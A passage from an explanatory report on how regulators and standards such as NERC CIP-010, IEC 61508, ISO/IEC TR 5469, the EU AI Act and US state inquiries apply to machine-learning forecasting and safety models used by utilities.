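The agencies do ask companies to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. Suppose a company checks 100 generators every day, and five fail in a year. A model that gives a useful warning for four of those failures but wrongly flags 1% of daily checks would produce about 365 false alarms a year. The plan requires false alarms to be rare, so it would rule this model out, even though a 1% error rate sounds low.

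Buying a model from a vendor makes these checks harder. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to negotiate contracts that disclose AI features, to ask vendors to report signs that a model can give bad advice, and to keep the ability to turn those features off. Stewart and colleagues note that smaller utilities often can't get providers to adjust their products and have less freedom to test alternatives. Larger utilities have their own test facilities and research partners. Smaller utilities may therefore rely most on vendors' models even though they are least able to check them.

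Small utilities can pool their expertise. Dairyland Power Cooperative, for example, offers its in-house generative AI platform to other rural electric cooperatives. Cooperatives could test a shared predictive model better than each could afford to alone, but a fragile correlation in it would affect all of them.

### What NERC requires when software changes

The guidance is voluntary, but some cybersecurity rules for the North American grid are mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) administers reliability standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces in the US. Among these, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the computers that the main power system depends on. A legal article on AI in power generation (Mondaq, 2026) cites three of them: CIP-005 on electronic security perimeters, CIP-007 on system security, and CIP-010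 on changes to a system's configuration.

CIP-010 matters most for retraining. For the more important systems, a company keeps a *baseline*, a record of the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Before departing from this baseline, the company must authorise the change and work out which security controls it could affect. Afterwards, it must verify that those controls still work and update the baseline within 30 days. For the highest-impact systems, such as the largest control centres, it must also test the change first where technically feasible, and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

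These rules suit software that changes a few times a year. If each change took six hours of checks and paperwork, a model retrained every week would need 312 hours a year, and one retrained every day would need 2,190, more than a full-time job. The French load forecast described earlier has a separate version for each half-hour of the day. Updating every version daily would mean 17,520 changes a year, too many for anyone to approve individually. Mondaq also warns that the CIP requirements may be difficult to satisfy when AI models change often or run with little human oversight.

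It is less clear whether retraining counts as a change to the baseline. Retraining may change only the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned from data, and leave the program that runs the model the same. If the weights count as software, every retraining needs the full procedure, but if they count as data, a company could replace them without review, even though the new weights might change every forecast.

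A sensible compromise would be to approve the updating procedure once, limit how far one update can move the forecast, and keep the previous weights ready to restore. A person would review larger changes. The company would still need to check that its auditors accept this arrangement.

A CIP-010 review also checks whether a change has weakened security, not whether the model is still accurate. The region's new forecaster could pass every CIP check and still predict 850 MW on an overcast day. If nobody retrains it, growth in rooftop solar won't trigger a review, because the software has not changed.

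Some forecasting tools may fall outside the CIP standards, which focus on equipment whose failure or misuse could harm the main power system within 15 minutes. The standards could easily cover a program that automatically adjusts generators, but they might not cover a day-ahead forecast that an operator reviews.

NERC also published a white paper in November 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, which discusses these tools as support for the people who run the grid. The paper is advice and does not add requirements to the standards.

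Other duties apply to the result, regardless of how the company reached it. According to Mondaq, a generator that fails to deliver promised power during a shortage can face financial penalties, even when AI chose its bids or output. The article leaves open whether a company faces the same enforcement risk when an AI-driven decision, rather than a person, causes a reliability violation. Under NERC's guidelines, sanctions depend partly on whether the company had a compliance programme and reported the violation itself. A record of tests and fallbacks could therefore also help a company after an accident.

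### Can a learned component perform a safety function?

Plants apply stricter standards to equipment meant to prevent accidents, such as a system that shuts a valve when pressure gets dangerously high. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for *functional safety*, which means safety that depends on such a system working correctly. It sets four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), with tougher requirements at higher levels. For a safety function that the plant rarely needs, SIL 2 means that the average probability of a dangerous failure each time it is needed is between one in 1,000 and one in 100.

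Testing can show that such a figure is plausible. If a component failed in 1% of cases, the chance of it passing 299 independent tests would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So passing all 299 would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

That calculation assumes that the tests resemble the cases the component will handle. Suppose all 299 tests come from normal plant layouts, but 2% of future emergencies happen during a maintenance layout in which the model always fails. Its real failure rate is then at least 2%, too high for SIL 2, and thousands more tests on the normal layouts would not reveal this. A random split hides the same problem in fraud data.

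To assure software, IEC 61508 relies heavily on the development process. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement through the design to the code, and test that the code meets it. A neural network learns its weights from data, so nobody can trace an individual weight to a written requirement such as "close the valve above 12 bar". The software part of the standard's 2010 edition lists AI for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above, but that entry does not cover all learned models.

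ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses AI in more detail. It classifies AI components by how the system uses them and by how far existing methods can show that the technology is safe. A model might make a safety decision automatically, only help to diagnose faults in a safety system, or have no role in safety. Some AI can meet existing functional-safety standards, some needs additional methods, and some cannot yet meet the necessary requirements even with those methods.

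The region's load forecaster would normally have no safety function, although a bad forecast could indirectly put more strain on the grid. An anomaly detector that shuts a valve would be much harder to justify. One solution in the report is to supervise the AI with a simpler component. For example, a learned controller could choose the pump speed while a conventional pressure switch stops the pump above a fixed limit. The company then needs to prove only that the switch works, as long as the AI can't disable it and the two don't rely on the same faulty sensor.

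TR 5469 provides information but sets no requirements. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure, and that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT. The agencies also leave open whether explanation tools are good enough for operational technology, which matters if a company hopes to use one instead of a traceable design.

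### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act puts the strictest duties on AI systems it classifies as *high-risk*. Annex III lists AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that triggers an emergency shutdown when it detects dangerous pressure could count as high-risk. A load forecaster used for planning probably would not, though that depends on what its failure could cause.

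The Act's introductory text says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. An intrusion detector that only alerts a security team would therefore normally not be one, even at a power station.

Annex III treats AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk but excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. A bank's credit-scoring model can therefore be high-risk while the fraud model that checks the same loan application is not. This exclusion is less certain to cover a single model that does both jobs. Fraud models are still subject to other laws, including data protection law.

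Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their surroundings, and the Act mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Other articles require training data that suits the setting where the company will use the system, human oversight, and monitoring after sale. These duties address fragile correlations much more directly than NERC's security checks do. But the Act sets no limit on how much accuracy a water pressure model may lose after the utility replaces its pumps.

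The Act also covers retraining. A substantial modification normally requires a new *conformity assessment*, the check that a high-risk system meets the rules. If a system keeps learning in use, changes the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial, so a provider could describe in advance how a detector will update and within what limits. For utility safety components, the provider generally does this assessment itself, so an outside body may never test those limits.

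None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them. The duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI safety components in products that already need approval under EU product law, such as some machinery, start on 2 August 2028.

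### Inquiries in the US states and advice in Britain

US regulators are still finding out where utilities use AI. Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the electric sector had no widespread regulation of AI, and doubted that rules could keep pace with its adoption. A year later, three states had started inquiries or received requests for them.

Arizona was the first state to formally examine AI in the energy industry. Its Corporation Commission opened docket AU-00000A-26-0060 and asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in procurement, planning and forecasting, including load forecasting. According to Mondaq, Arizona was still the only state with such an examination as of August 2026, and the commission expected to hold a workshop in October.

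New York went further on 17 September, when its Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, the reports will cover how utilities use AI and whether it is machine learning or generative AI. The commission will use them to decide what further regulation it needs. One official described a possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure as a new category of risk. The order starts with the utilities' own accounts, although Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. National Grid, one of the utilities, said it would provide the requested inventory.

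The utilities had 60 days to file, so the first deadline was in mid-November if the period began on the day of the vote. The press has apparently not covered what the first reports contain.

Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned the state's utility regulator in October. Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, says they cited statements by Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI and want an extensive review covering electric, gas and water systems. They asked for details of each AI system, the level of human oversight and the rules governing its use, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*. They also asked about outside vendors, metering and maintenance technology in power plants. Avangrid also owns utilities in New York, so its reports there might answer some of Connecticut's questions.

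An inventory is a reasonable start, because a regulator can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists. But a complete list of a utility's AI systems wouldn't show, for example, that its load forecasts for noon had been getting less accurate for two years. To find fragile models, the regulator would also need to ask when each one was last trained, how its errors have changed since then, and when the company last tested the fallback.

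In *Ethical AI Use in the Energy Sector* (May 2025), Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, advises companies on AI governance, risk management and staff skills, and asks them to match their precautions to the risk. A supplier or network company could depart from this guidance and still meet its legal duties, but following it would not excuse a breach of existing laws or licence conditions.

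### Which rules bind, and is there evidence that they work?

| Measure | Legal force | What it would check in a model that has gone out of date |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's CIP standards | Mandatory for covered systems | Security after a software change |
| EU AI Act | Mandatory for listed uses from December 2027 | Accuracy and robustness throughout use |
| New York's order | Mandatory reporting | Where and how utilities use AI |
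| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Whether a safety function is reliable enough |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Information only | How the system uses AI, and whether known methods can show it is safe |
| CISA and ASD's ACSC guidance | Advice | Drift, alarms and fallback thresholds |
| NERC's white paper | Advice | Use of AI by grid operators |
| Ofgem's guidance | Advice | Governance and risk management |

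Official advice can still have legal consequences. Mondaq notes that someone harmed by an AI-related failure might accuse an electricity generator of negligence for inadequate testing or oversight. A court could then ask why the company ignored well-known official advice, although it would not have to treat that advice as the legal standard. Ordinary insurance policies may exclude losses related to AI or cyber incidents.

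Some evidence supports individual techniques, such as the combined forecasts during the French lockdown and the physical checks on water systems, but it does not show that a rule requiring them would prevent outages. CISA and ASD's ACSC list improved safety and reliability as benefits of human oversight but give no measurements of either. The EU's duties are too new to have a record, and New York's reporting has only just begun.

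A record of compliance would not be enough to fill this gap. If NERC found fewer violations of its change-management rules, companies might have become more careful, or they might be retraining their models less often, which could make a load forecaster less accurate.

Utilities could gather more direct evidence through drills. On ten ordinary days a year, the region's operator could switch to its fallback while the main model runs in the background. It could then compare the errors of the two and record how much extra reserve it needed and how long staff took to switch. If regulators collected these results from many utilities, they could see whether companies required to keep a fallback recover faster than those only advised to keep one.
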